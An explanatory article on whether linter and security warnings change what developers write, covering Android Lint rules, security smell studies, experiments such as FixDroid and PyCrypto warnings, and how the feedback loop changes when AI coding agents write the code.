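# Do linter warnings change what developers write, and would they work on AI-written code?

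## What linters do and how a warning is supposed to work

A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and reports places that match a list of troublesome patterns. Developers usually see these reports as coloured underlines in their editor or as automatic comments on a change they have proposed. Each report, called a warning, is a short message about a particular place in the code. Some warnings include a quick fix, which is a correction the developer can apply in one step. Programs that examine code without running it are called static analysers, and linters are the fast and fairly shallow kind.

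When a program downloads a file from `http://example.org/data`, the file travels unencrypted, so anyone on the network in between can read it or swap it for another. The successor to http, https, encrypts the same traffic. If the server supports both, switching to https means adding one letter to the address, and several linters flag addresses that use http. JetBrains builds such a check into its code editors, and its *Link with unencrypted protocol* explains that an attacker between the two computers could access the data.

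### Lint and code smells

Linters are named after lint, a program that Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs to check C code. C compilers at the time had to be fast, so they skipped much of the checking they could have done. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978) explains that lint did this checking separately, without the same need for speed. Lint also reported code that was legal but odd. For example, the test `x < 0` never succeeds if `x` cannot hold negative numbers. A program containing that test would compile and run, but the programmer had probably meant something else, so lint printed "degenerate unsigned comparison".

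Johnson knew that lint could not determine many of the things it checked for. Whether a program ever calls a given function may depend on the input, for example, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Lint therefore treated a function as used if any line mentioned it. Johnson accepted some of the resulting mistakes as "merely annoying, not fatal", but he wrote that if too few messages uncover real bugs, the messages lose their credibility and hide the important ones. He let programmers suppress warnings where they knew better by adding a comment, such as `/* NOTREACHED */`, that silences lint about that spot. He also noticed that users report a wrong complaint immediately but hardly ever notice a bug that lint has missed.

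Kent Beck coined the term "code smell" two decades later, and Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring*, about restructuring code without changing what it does, made it popular. Fowler defined a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the ..." (quoted in *Code smells, explained*, Bergmann, 2026). Examples include duplicated code and functions that have grown too long. Beck and Fowler declined to say how long is too long, on the ground that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". A linter has no intuition, so somebody has to turn the hunch into a rule that gives a definite yes or no for every line, and this loses some of the judgement.

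A bug found in 2014 shows how a smell differs from a fault. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the one statement after it. A widely used implementation of SSL, the forerunner of the encryption behind https, accepted invalid certificates because someone had accidentally repeated a line after such an `if`, and the second copy ran every time. Google's C++ linter checks for those braces and would have caught the bug, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). But most `if` statements without braces do no harm.

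A security smell is a code smell that suggests a possible vulnerability. In *The Seven Sins*, Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) searched scripts that set up servers for seven security smells, including plain http addresses and passwords written directly into the code. They found 1,326 such passwords.

### Compilers, tests and deeper analysers

A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It accepts the http address, which breaks none of those rules. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A test of the download also passes, because the file arrives. The linter checks every line, including lines that no test reaches, but it doesn't show what happens when the program runs.

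The crudest way to write the http rule is to search the text for "http", but this can flag code that contains no address. Lightrun reproduces a developer's complaint that Microsoft's linter DevSkim flagged the line `constructor(private http: Http)` as an insecure address, although `http` is only a variable name there.

Many linters work on an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the program's grammatical structure. For the line `url = "http://example.org/data"`, the tree has a node for the assignment, with one branch for the name `url` and another for the string. A rule that looks for `http` can check only strings, so a variable called `http` doesn't trigger it. Bandit, a security linter for Python, builds such a tree for each file and runs its rules on the nodes.

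The tree doesn't record the values that variables will hold. A program might store "http" in one variable and "api.com" in another, then join them later. The documentation for one linter rule, *no http urls*, lists this case among those the rule misses. Catching it requires data-flow analysis, which traces where each value can travel. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, tracing values within a single function is usually fast, but tracing them across a whole program takes far more time and computing power.

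*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how a deeper search by Facebook's analyser, Infer, found a crash in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by following a chain of 61 steps through several functions. But Infer needs around 15 minutes for a typical change. According to Google, an analysis that runs inside an editor should finish in under a second, ideally in a tenth of a second. The linter's advantage is that it can give just-in-time feedback, a warning that appears while the developer is still writing the line.

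### The feedback loop

For a warning to do all that its designers hope, five things have to happen.

1. The rule fires: the linter matches the http address and marks the line.
2. The developer notices the mark.
3. The developer understands what is wrong with http and what to use instead.
4. The developer changes the address to https and checks that the download still works.
5. Next time, the developer writes https unprompted.

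Research on warnings in general describes a similar sequence. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) divides the path of a security message into delivery, processing and application. In delivery, people must notice the message and pay attention long enough to take it in. In processing, they must understand it and learn what to do about it. In application, they must remember the lesson and recognise new situations where it applies. Each stage can fail separately. For instance, people stop noticing a signal they see too often, and someone may understand the danger without knowing how to avoid it.

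Cranor adds that people skip or repeat stages. Linters make skipping easy, because a quick fix lets a developer go from noticing a warning to changing the code in one click, without understanding the problem. The code is then as safe as if the developer had thought about it. Cranor also points out that users may not need to recognise a hazard themselves if a warning appears automatically wherever it occurs. A team could therefore have clean code but go back to writing http if someone switched the linter off.

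Whether that matters depends on what people want from the tool. DevSkim is meant both to fix vulnerabilities where they arise and to build developers' awareness, according to its project description as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The fourth step is also much easier to study than the fifth. A project's history records that a line changed, but showing that a developer learned something requires evidence of what they write when there is no warning.

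### Counting good and bad warnings

Suppose a project uses http in 50 places where https is available. (All numbers here are invented.) A linter raises 40 warnings, of which 30 are correct. Eight of the ten incorrect warnings are for the names of XML schemas, which look like web addresses but serve only as identifiers, so no program ever fetches them. Microsoft's *Do not use insecure URLs (no-insecure-url)* describes a rule that makes an exception for these names, but the imaginary linter has no such exception. The other two are for links that appear in a help text but that the program never opens.

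| | Code changed | Code left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong warnings | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All warnings | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Suppose some code contains 50 items with a problem, and a linter flags 40 items, 30 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that have the problem, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of items with the problem that the linter flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The fix rate is the share of warnings after which someone changes the flagged code. If that happens after 22 of the 40 warnings, the fix rate is 55%.

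Google's engineers use the term "effective false positive" for a warning on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the warning was correct. There are 18 of these, and ten of them were technically correct. For example, DevSkim's message for the http pattern refers to an address "without TLS". TLS is the encryption layer that https adds, and a developer who has never heard of it may well ignore the warning, even though the warning is correct and the data still travels unencrypted. The warnings on the two links in the help text were false alarms, but the developers changed the links anyway for tidiness, so those warnings do not count as effective false positives.

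In this example, the fix rate and the share of effective false positives add up to 100% only because changing the code is the one positive action counted. Opening a task for later might also count. A fix rate counts all fixes made after a warning, including any the warning did not cause.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure in real code, because there is no complete list of the bugs in it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* makes no claim about recall and counts only the missed bugs that later came to light in some other way.

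A linter's measured precision depends on who decides whether its warnings are correct. Rahman and colleagues built a linter for their seven smells and reported 99% precision on scripts for Puppet, a tool that configures servers. Reis, Abreu and colleagues tested it on other projects in *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (2022). When two of the researchers judged 502 warnings, precision was 64% in one sample and 55% in another. When the team asked the projects' owners, it fell to 28%. The owners accepted one of 73 warnings about http.

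Developers sometimes have good reasons to use http, such as when the address points to a server on their own machine or nothing sensitive passes over the connection. Still, the 28% needs some caution because it rests on clear answers to 33 of the 228 reports that the researchers filed. Responses were more favorable in earlier work by Rahman and colleagues, where development teams agreed to fix 148 of the 212 smells they responded to. Owners who reply that a warning does not matter in their code are also judging whether it is worth acting on, so the figure is closer to a count of effective false positives than to precision in the strict sense.

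### When a model writes the code

The explanation so far assumes that the person who reads a warning wrote the line it flags. AI coding assistants, language models that propose code for a developer to accept or reject, weaken that assumption. Coding agents weaken it further. They are AI models that read a whole repository, edit files and run commands with little supervision. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a JetBrains survey in which 90% of developers use coding agents every week. The 47% in the title comes from the same survey and is probably only an estimate.

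*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, of whom 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half said that their organisations rely on agents to review their own code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and has an interest in such numbers, but people probably do understand their own code better than code they didn't write.

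The first step of the loop works the same way on AI-written code, since a rule matches a line regardless of who wrote it. Noticing the warning, however, requires someone to be looking. A developer who accepts several hundred lines at once may look at few of them, and an agent receives the warning only if its setup runs the linter and passes it the output.

Understanding is the step that depends most on the author. Whether an http address is a fault depends on facts the line doesn't show, such as what data passes through it and whether the server supports https. The person who typed the address probably knows these facts, but someone who asked an agent for a download feature may not. Changing the address safely takes similar knowledge, because other parts of the program may rely on the old one. The fifth step assumes that the author will remember the lesson. A warning does not change a model's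 weights, the numbers set by training, so the lesson is lost when the session ends unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions or uses it in later training.

Johnson faced a small version of this problem in 1978. Two programs, yacc and lex, generated C code that could contain hundreds of unreachable statements. He made lint ignore these statements by default, since "there is typically nothing the user can do about them". That was sensible for code that nobody edits. Suppressing warnings is a much worse solution for AI-written code, because it sits in the same files as everyone else's and people have to maintain it.

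Two questions remain. The first is whether warnings change what developers write, since code improves for many reasons and a developer might have made the same fix without the warning. The second is whether the loop still works when a model writes the code and the warning goes either to the model or to a person who has never read the line.

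## How a rule for an unsafe pattern is built

Someone has to write the rule behind each linter warning. Android Lint, the linter in Google's tools for building Android apps, is a convenient example because anyone can read its rules and add new ones. It came out in 2011, and Google now runs it on all its own Java and Kotlin code, according to Google's *Writing a Lint Check*. Most Android apps use one or both of these languages. Developers usually see the warnings in Android Studio, the official editor for Android apps.

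### From files to a warning

Android Lint reads an Android app's XML files as well as its code. Every app has an XML manifest that declares its screens, its permissions and how other apps may contact it. Other XML files hold screen layouts and translated texts. Android Lint turns Java and Kotlin code into the same kind of syntax tree, so one rule can cover both languages, and it treats XML as a tree of tags and attributes. It always processes the manifest first, then the other XML, then the code, so a rule can collect information from the XML and compare it with the code later. One built-in rule does this to check that the values a program inserts into a text fit the placeholders in every translation.

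The part of a rule that looks for the problem is a small program called a detector. The detector registers the elements it needs, such as calls to a method with a particular name. Lint then searches the files and runs the detector's code each time it reaches one of those elements.

One example is Lint's rule about `SecureRandom`, a Java class that produces random numbers for security purposes, such as making encryption keys. If a programmer gives it a fixed starting number, or seed, the sequence can become predictable. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed version of the rule's detector, which works in four steps.

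1. It registers the method name `setSeed`, so Lint runs it on every call to a method of that name.
2. It checks that the method belongs to `SecureRandom`, because an unrelated class could also have a `setSeed` method.
3. It tries to work out the value of the seed. Lint has a helper for this that can follow simple arithmetic. Given `x = 5` and `y = 2 * x`, the helper finds that `y` is 10.
4. If the seed has a fixed value, the detector reports the call.

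The third step limits what the rule can find. If the seed comes from another part of the program, the helper may be unable to determine its value. The detector then reports nothing, even if the seed is the same number every time.

A Lint report consists of a location, a message and sometimes a quick fix. The location is a range of characters in a file, which Android Studio marks with a red underline for an error or a yellow highlight for a warning. Lint checks the text in the editor, including unsaved changes, so a mark can appear while the developer is typing. When Lint runs as part of a build, an error can stop the build.

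Lint can't recheck the whole project after every few keystrokes, so in the editor it has access only to the current file. A rule that needs both the manifest and the code will not run there unless its author has declared that it can also work with one of them alone. Google calls this a common mistake among new authors, who find that their rule passes its tests but never shows up in the editor.

Teams can also package rules with a library, so that every project using the library gets them. The Android Open Source Project's *Adding custom lint checks* explains the procedure, and Fakorede and colleagues found 245 repositories on GitHub that use it.

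### Two rules in full

Android runs each app in isolation but lets apps exchange messages and data through inter-component communication (ICC). In *Security Code Smells in Android ICC* (2018), Gadient, Ghafari and colleagues at the University of Bern identified twelve security smells in this traffic, drawing on 53 papers and two collections of test apps. For each smell, they described the symptom in the code, how to detect it, the limitations of that method, and a mitigation. They then wrote twelve detectors for Android Lint, averaging 115 lines each.

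One of the smells is the persisted permission. Suppose a photo app calls `grantUriPermission()` to let a printing app read one picture. The photo app should later call `revokeUriPermission()` to end that access. If the developer forgets the second call, the printing app can keep its access for longer than intended.

The symptom is a grant without a corresponding revocation. To find it reliably, a detector would have to match each revocation to its grant. The Bern detector applies a cruder test and reports a grant only if the app contains no revocation at all. Suppose the photo app also shares a picture with a messaging app and revokes that permission correctly. The detector would then miss the unrevoked grant to the printing app. Gadient and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To mitigate the unsafe pattern, they advise developers to revoke each permission when the other app no longer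 needs it, or to send the data itself instead of permission to fetch it.

The other rule concerns common task affinity. Android groups the screens a user goes through for one job, such as writing an email, into a task. The task affinity setting in the manifest influences which task a screen belongs to. Apps with the same affinity can lay their screens over each other's, so a malicious app could place a fake screen on top of a real one.

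The symptom here is a task affinity that is not empty, and the detector checks for exactly that. The mitigation is to set the task affinity to an empty string for the whole app and make exceptions only for screens that are safe to share. Gadient and colleagues listed no limitation for this rule, but in their tests it produced more false positives than most of the others. Some apps used the setting deliberately to keep their screens separate, which the detector could not take into account.

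The rule fired on 99% of the apps in the study. Android's default value gives no protection, and few developers change it. *Developer Tool Support for Security Code Smells* (Briner, 2021), a later bachelor's thesis at Bern, examined 34 warnings about task affinity from a similar detector. Only seven concerned a value that someone had put in the manifest, and the other 27 a missing setting.

A rule that fires on nearly every app doesn't help anyone decide which apps need attention. The danger it flags may still be real, but the rule mostly detects an unsafe default. Gadient and colleagues suggest that Android should make the empty value the default, which would protect new apps without developers having to read a warning.

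### A verifier that accepts every server

A rule can also miss a flaw when the code is written slightly differently. When an app connects to a server over https, the server presents a certificate, and the app should check that the certificate belongs to the host it is connecting to. Developers can supply their own code for this check, called a host name verifier. A verifier that always returns `true` accepts every host. GitHub's *Unsafe hostname verification* describes how an attacker could then intercept a connection and present a different certificate that looks valid. The app would then exchange encrypted data with the attacker.

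*A Stitch in Time* (Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, 2017) showed that Android Lint flagged a verifier that just returned `true` but missed a slightly more complex one that was also insecure. The paper attributed this to Lint's limited data-flow analysis. To catch the flaw in every form, a tool would have to work out that the method returns `true` for any host name, which is much harder than spotting a single `return true`.

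Nguyen and colleagues thought this inconsistency would confuse developers. It could also mislead them, because someone who has seen Lint flag the obvious version may reasonably assume that a verifier without a warning is safe.

Lint still has a rule of this kind, which Google describes as a search for verifiers that always return `true`. It runs while the developer types. In its security advice, Google recommends using a configuration file instead of custom code to check certificates. A linter could enforce that advice by flagging every custom verifier. This would increase recall by catching the indirect versions too, but it would reduce precision by also flagging verifiers that work properly.

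### What the twelve rules found

Gadient and colleagues asked which smells are known, how common they are in ordinary apps, and how well they indicate vulnerabilities. They answered the first question with the list of twelve smells. For the second, they collected 3,471 open-source apps and managed to build 1,487 of them. They then kept only the latest release of each project, which left 732 apps.

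Fewer than 1% of these apps had no smells, but that figure depends almost entirely on the task affinity rule. The next most common smell, an unprotected message that other apps can intercept, appeared in only 11% of apps, and two of the twelve smells never appeared. The average app had about 1.4 to 1.5 kinds of smell, or about 0.4 to 0.5 without task affinity.

To answer the third question, two people inspected the 100 apps with the most smells. One was a co-author of the paper, a senior developer with more than five years of experience, and the other was a junior developer from outside the team. They first checked whether each warning matched the definition of the smell, and most of the detectors did well. They then looked for smells the detectors had missed, checking only the 7,241 places that a helper tool had picked out because they contained relevant calls, and found missed smells in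 under 2% of them.

They then judged whether each smell exposed the app to an attack, with much weaker results. The senior developer rated 5.3% of the smells as critical and 38.5% as "uncertain", meaning that a risk might exist but was difficult to confirm by hand. The rest looked harmless. The paper rounds the combined 43.8% to about half and concludes that these smells "in fact represent vulnerabilities". The ratings don't support that, because only the critical smells were clearly dangerous.

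Even these figures may be too high for ordinary apps, because the inspectors had instructions to treat all user data as sensitive and the 100 apps were the worst of the collection. Just two of the rules accounted for more than 72% of the critical cases. One finds apps that accept broadcast messages without checking the sender's permissions, and the other finds messages that another app could alter and send with the original app's permissions. The rule for unprotected messages produced 77% of the false alarms about vulnerabilities.

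Precision therefore depends on what the rule is supposed to find. Most of these detectors were precise at finding smells, but at most 44% of the smells pointed to a vulnerability. The two inspectors also disagreed about many of the alterable messages, which the junior developer considered safe and the senior developer considered a possible risk. Gadient and colleagues thought the senior developer's view was more accurate. A developer who receives such a warning has to make the same judgement, perhaps with no more experience than the junior inspector.

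Three members of the Bern team had already carried out a larger survey, first presented in 2017. Ghafari, Gadient and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Security Smells in Android*, described 28 smells and searched for ten of them in about 46,000 apps from Google's official store. Most apps had at least three of the ten. The researchers inspected 160 apps by hand and concluded that the smells were a good indicator of vulnerabilities.

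The detectors in the 2018 study can show a warning in Android Studio with an explanation, a suggested remedy and links to further reading. But the team ran them on finished projects, whose developers never received the warnings, and none of the study's three questions was about whether the feedback changed anyone's code. Gadient and colleagues argued that feedback during development makes problems easier to fix and helps developers learn from their mistakes, but they left a trial with developers at work for future research.

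Their data do give some idea of what happens without such warnings. Only 33 of the 732 projects had released updates that added or removed a smell. Many of these updates introduced new features, such as sharing data with other apps, and the team suspected the developers were thinking about the features rather than security.

### Adding quick fixes

A warning leaves the developer to work out the repair. Nguyen and colleagues criticised Android Lint for this in 2017 and built a plug-in, FixDroid, that offered secure replacement code for some problems. Briner later built an Android Studio plug-in that detects six of the twelve Bern smells and offers a quick fix for each.

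Some of these fixes need little input from the developer. For task affinity, the plug-in inserts the empty value and adds a comment explaining the change. If an app defines its own permission but doesn't specify how strictly Android should guard it, the plug-in opens a window that explains the possible levels and lets the developer choose. For an unprotected message, the plug-in offers up to five options, such as naming the one component that may receive the message, requiring a permission, or ignoring the warning.

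The fix for a persisted permission is less complete. The plug-in adds a method that revokes the permission, but the developer has to call it from the right place, because the plug-in can't determine when the other app will finish. The warning may stay on the screen even after the developer has done this correctly.

Briner also changed how the plug-in detects this smell. It counts the grants and revocations for each shared item, but only within the current file. If the photo app makes all its calls in one file, the plug-in can detect that the printing app still has access. But it raises a false alarm if a correct revocation is in another file. The earlier Bern detector accepted any revocation anywhere in the app, so it could miss real cases of the smell.

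The other six smells got no quick fix because the code contains too little information to choose one. For example, an app that displays web pages should restrict which addresses it opens, but a plug-in can't tell whether the developer's restrictions are adequate. Links that open an app directly may need changes on a web server, which the editor can't make.

Briner tested the plug-in on 25 randomly chosen apps, plus several others known to contain the rarer smells, and it found 92 smells. The thesis gives the share it fixed as 91% in one place and 77% in another, while the counts for the individual smells add up to 89 of 92. These figures all depend on Briner's own judgement of whether a fix was useful. Briner counted all 41 unprotected messages as successes, assuming without testing that the developer would pick the right option.

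Quick fixes can also damage a working app. Emptying the task affinity disables overlays that an app might need, such as information shown during a phone call. In *Detection and Correction of Android-specific Code Smells and Energy Bugs*, Fatima, Anwar and colleagues wrote Android Lint rules for 15 problems affecting battery use and maintainability, and offered corrections for eight of them. When they applied the corrections to nine apps, 84% left the app running smoothly, so a developer who accepts a quick fix still needs to test the result.

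### Rules written by language models

Many rules take only a sentence or two to state, but writing the detector requires detailed knowledge of Android Lint. Fakorede and colleagues tested whether language models could write detectors from plain descriptions of 113 existing Android Lint rules. For the `SecureRandom` rule, they told the model that a fixed seed makes the numbers predictable, and it had to write a detector like the one described earlier. They then ran each rule's original tests on the model's version.

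The researchers tested four models in several setups. In the simplest, a model had only the description. In another, it could revise its detector up to four times after reading compiler errors and messages from failed tests. They also tried adding relevant extracts from Lint's documentation to this process. The table shows the share of rules for which a model produced a detector that passed.

| Help given | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Kimi K2.7 Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
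|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, one attempt | 14% | 13% | 33% | 34% |
| Description only, any of five attempts | 32% | 38% | 48% | 61% |
| Up to four revisions | 50% | 50% | 66% | 81% |
| Revisions and documentation | 57% | 69% | 75% | 85% |

At first, most of the detectors didn't compile. The models often invented parts of Lint or used real ones incorrectly. The compiler's error messages point to such mistakes, so the stronger models could usually correct them without the documentation. The documentation helped the weaker models more.

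Mistakes in the logic were harder to repair. Of the detectors that compiled but never passed their tests, 87% missed code they should have flagged. About half of the failing detectors reported nothing, and most of the rest caught some cases but not others. Documentation didn't help with these mistakes, since it explains how to use Lint but not how to recognise a particular flaw. Rules that had to examine both code and XML passed 55% of the time, compared with 72% for rules that examined only XML.

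The models needed more than a description to reach the higher success rates. They had no access to the test code, but they used messages from failed tests to revise their detectors, and a developer with a new idea for a rule would first have to write such tests. Fakorede and colleagues also removed 35 rules, either because the description left out something the tests required or because passing depended on other rules. Including those rules lowers the average pass rate with full help from 71.5% to 57.4%. The strongest models available by the end of 2026 would probably do better, because the researchers chose theirs from May and June rankings that year and left out a more expensive Claude model. Each successful detector cost between $0.12 and $0.35.

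The tests were better at catching missed problems than false alarms. On faulty code, a detector had to raise the right kind of warning, but the tests didn't check whether it marked the right place or added unnecessary warnings. Only some of the rules had thorough tests on clean code. False alarms may therefore be more common than the test results indicate.

In everyday use, though, people notice false alarms far more easily than missed problems, as Johnson found with lint. If a model writes a detector that never fires, its output looks the same as a good detector's output on clean code. The simplest way to tell them apart is to run the detector on an example that contains the flaw.

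## Experiments with warnings shown while people code

A working detector improves security only if developers respond to its warnings. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare people who get the warnings while writing code with people who don't. Nguyen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2017 with FixDroid, their Android Studio plug-in.

### FixDroid

FixDroid looks for 13 security mistakes, including plain http addresses and fixed seeds for random numbers. Like Android Lint, it highlights the suspicious code, but it also puts a warning icon beside the line number. Hovering over the code or the icon shows an explanation. For eight of the 13 mistakes, clicking the icon applies a quick fix.

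The team added the icon after a first trial in which none of the three participants noticed the highlighting. These were Android developers from the lead author's institute, who worked on short tasks with a researcher sitting beside them. In the next trial, nine professional developers worked remotely using the version with the icon. All nine said they noticed the icon, but only three noticed the highlighted code.

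When developers were asked to encrypt a piece of text, a task for which FixDroid had no quick fix yet, all nine read the warnings, but eight still wrote insecure encryption. The task involves several choices, such as the encryption method, the key and a random starting value, and one bad choice can make the result insecure. Searching online may not help much either, because every page that participants in the main study reported copying encryption code from contained at least one insecure example.

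Nguyen and colleagues then added a quick fix for encryption and began the main experiment, with 39 developers and students. Each participant received a small practice app with three tasks:

- Connect to a server by completing its address. The server accepted both http and https.
- Encrypt a text.
- Look up a user's age in a database. If the program pastes the user's name straight into the database query, an attacker can enter text that the database treats as a command. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the queries. The safe way is to put a placeholder in the query and supply the name separately.

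Participants could run a test to check that their code worked, but the test did not check security. Both groups had Android Lint switched on, and only one also had FixDroid's warnings and quick fixes, so the experiment compared FixDroid with Android's ordinary warnings rather than with no warnings. Part of FixDroid's advantage may still have come from flagging mistakes that Lint missed.

For the connection and encryption tasks, the share of secure solutions was more than twice as high with FixDroid. For the database task there was little difference, and the paper doesn't explain why. FixDroid had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

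Across all three tasks, the odds ratio for secure code with FixDroid was 19.55. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a developer had a 20% chance of writing secure code without FixDroid, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 19.55 gives odds of about 4.9, or a chance of 83%, so secure code would be about four times as likely, not 19.55 times.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.42 to 157.84. For the same developer, that means a chance between 38% and 98% with FixDroid. The experiment is decent evidence that FixDroid helped these participants, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes the same effect on every task, which doesn't fit the database result.

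The interval is so wide mainly because there were few participants. Nguyen and colleagues emailed 210,854 developers with apps in Google's official store, and 16 of them completed the study. The first emails didn't mention security. But developers wanted to know what the plug-in did before installing it, so later emails said it helped them write secure code. The developers who agreed to take part may well have cared more about security than most developers do. The other participants were students in Germany, who received 25 euros each.

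Of the 146 people whose progress the paper reports, 88 completed no task and were left out of the analysis. If FixDroid had driven away the people it annoyed, the results would make it look better than it was. There is no obvious sign of this, since 52% of the FixDroid group completed no task, compared with 67% of the other group. But the server assigned newcomers based on how many valid participants each group already had, rather than purely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

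It is also hard to know which part of FixDroid helped, because participants got the icon, the explanations and the quick fixes together. Twelve of 19 people in the FixDroid group said they had used a quick fix, though other figures in the paper imply that the group had 13 people. The encryption results suggest that quick fixes mattered, since the developers in the earlier trial had read the explanations and mostly failed. This is weak evidence, though, because they were different people.

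### Warnings from an encryption library

Programmers usually use a library for encryption instead of writing their own, and the library can issue warnings. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python, to print a warning whenever a program used one of its weak options. The warning appears when the program runs, so this isn't linting in the strict sense. But the developer is usually still working on the code at that point, and the warning appears whichever editor they use.

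The warning names the weak option and the line that used it, describes the danger, offers secure code to copy and explains how to turn the warning off. The researchers randomly assigned Python developers to the modified library or the original and gave them two tasks, encrypting a text and storing an encryption key in a password-protected file. To encourage secure code, they had participants imagine an app for volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places. The final analysis covered 53 people, nearly all professionals.

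With the modified library, 51% of the solutions were secure, compared with 27% for the original. However, the people who finished saw only 11 warnings between them. It is more informative to look just at code containing a mistake that the modified library could detect:

| | Made secure | Left insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 8 | 3 |
| No warning shown | 1 | 21 |

Developers fixed 73% of the mistakes they were warned about but only 5% of comparable mistakes without a warning, so it is unlikely that they would have made the same changes anyway. The odds ratio is 56, but the share of secure code was only 16 times as high with warnings, so large odds ratios like FixDroid's can make an effect look bigger than it is.

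Dropouts are a problem here too. In the group with the modified library, 90 of 115 people left before the end, compared with 34 of 62 in the other group. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings can't explain most of the difference. Even if all five had ignored the advice, the success rate would still be about 50%.

In five of the eight successful fixes, the developer switched to the recommended encryption method but combined it with a different setting from the one suggested, which was also secure by the study's standards. Two of these five developers seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. Of the three people who left their code insecure, one tried to switch the warning off.

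The warnings also missed half of the 22 insecure solutions in the group with the modified library, even though Gorski and colleagues chose the tasks themselves and wrote the warnings to suit them. Some participants, for example, used a kind of encryption that the warnings didn't cover. Developers working on their own projects have far more ways to make a mistake that no rule covers. FixDroid's test was similarly favourable, because its tasks involved mistakes the tool could recognise.

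### When the recommended fix goes out of date

A quick fix relies on security advice, which changes over time. When a program turns a password into an encryption key, it repeats a calculation many times to make each guess slower for an attacker. The recommended number of repetitions has to rise as computers get faster. FixDroid warned when code used fewer than 1,000 repetitions and offered to insert exactly 1,000, a minimum it took from a standard published in 2000.

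A year after FixDroid came out, Gorski and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on FixDroid, counted anything below 10,000 as insecure. Code that FixDroid had "fixed" in 2017 would therefore have failed their 2018 marking scheme. The developer would have had no reason to look at it again, because applying the quick fix also removed the warning.

FixDroid's other encryption fix also has a weakness. It inserts AES, a standard encryption method, in a setting called CBC, which pads the last block of a message but doesn't detect tampering on its own. An attacker who can send altered messages and learn whether the padding is valid may be able to work out the original text. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay described this attack in 2002, and Nguyen and colleagues cite his article in their list of secure settings. A setting called GCM, which they also counted as secure, checks for tampering and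 is usually a better choice for new code.

CBC can still be safe if the program adds its own check. But a quick fix puts the same setting into many programs, often at the request of people who don't know these details. Whoever maintains the linter has to update the rule along with the fix, or the linter won't flag the outdated code that its own fix inserts.

### Outdated libraries in real projects

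Libraries become outdated too, and older versions may have known security holes. Developers often put off updating them for fear of breaking a working app. *Up2Dep*, by Nguyen, Derr and colleagues, describes an Android Studio plug-in that tries to address this fear. The plug-in checks which parts of a library the app uses and whether they still exist in newer versions, then recommends the latest version or the newest one that should work without changes to the app.

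The researchers released Up2Dep in 2020 and followed 56 developers for 81 days as they worked on real projects, rather than the practice apps used in the FixDroid experiment. Thirty of the developers applied 116 quick fixes, and the paper reports that these fixed 116 outdated libraries. But 32 of the quick fixes only showed where the app used a library, so only 84 were updates, 80 of them to the latest version. Eight of the 116 concerned libraries with security problems, including four copies of a library that let attackers bypass a check on a server's certificate.

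Twenty-two developers sent 60 comments on individual fixes, and 80% of the comments said the warning was correct and useful. Four reported a false alarm. In some of these cases, the new version of a library no longer came with another library that the app needed. Up2Dep didn't check for this, so the update could break the app, as developers had feared. The researchers later extended the plug-in to check these indirect dependencies.

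The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the updates would have happened anyway. It also can't provide a fix rate, because the researchers chose not to record ignored warnings, thinking this might be too intrusive. Up2Dep does show that some developers will accept quick fixes in projects they care about, but these developers had chosen to install the plug-in, so they probably wanted such help.

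### How developers decide what to do

The experiments with FixDroid and PyCrypto mostly measured the finished code. *What Questions Remain?* (Thomas, Lipford and colleagues, 2016) examines how people reason about a warning. It reports interviews with 13 professionals as they used ASIDE, a plug-in that flags security problems in web applications, on a banking program they hadn't written.

They did well on the four security warnings. All 13 chose the right quick fix for an unchecked user name and described a correct remedy for SQL injection. Eleven chose the right fix for text that the program showed on a web page without first making it safe. The fourth warning was harder because the program immediately converted the suspicious input into a number, which made an attack impossible but could cause an error. Ten participants recognised this or suggested a suitable correction.

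These are favourable conditions. The researchers led participants to each warning and asked for a response, so nobody could overlook one. They also wrote the explanations by hand for these lines, which a real linter can't do. Participants only had to choose or describe a fix, not check that it worked.

The interviews are more useful for showing how participants made their decisions. Participants spent most of their thinking time trying to understand the program. They then looked for a way to exploit the flagged code, and if they couldn't find one, they tended to call the warning a false positive. Two dismissed the warning about unsafe text on a web page because they assumed another part of the program had already checked the data. Thomas and colleagues disagreed, because good practice is to make the text safe anyway in case an earlier check fails.

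Participants wanted examples of what an attacker could do, but ASIDE's explanations didn't include any. Only five opened the longer help pages without prompting, although those who saw them liked the sample code. Participants also wanted quick fixes, but were unhappy if none of the options matched the kind of input they expected. In earlier tests of ASIDE, students had worried that its fixes would break their code, but only two of the 13 professionals did. Most doubted instead whether the fix would make the code secure.

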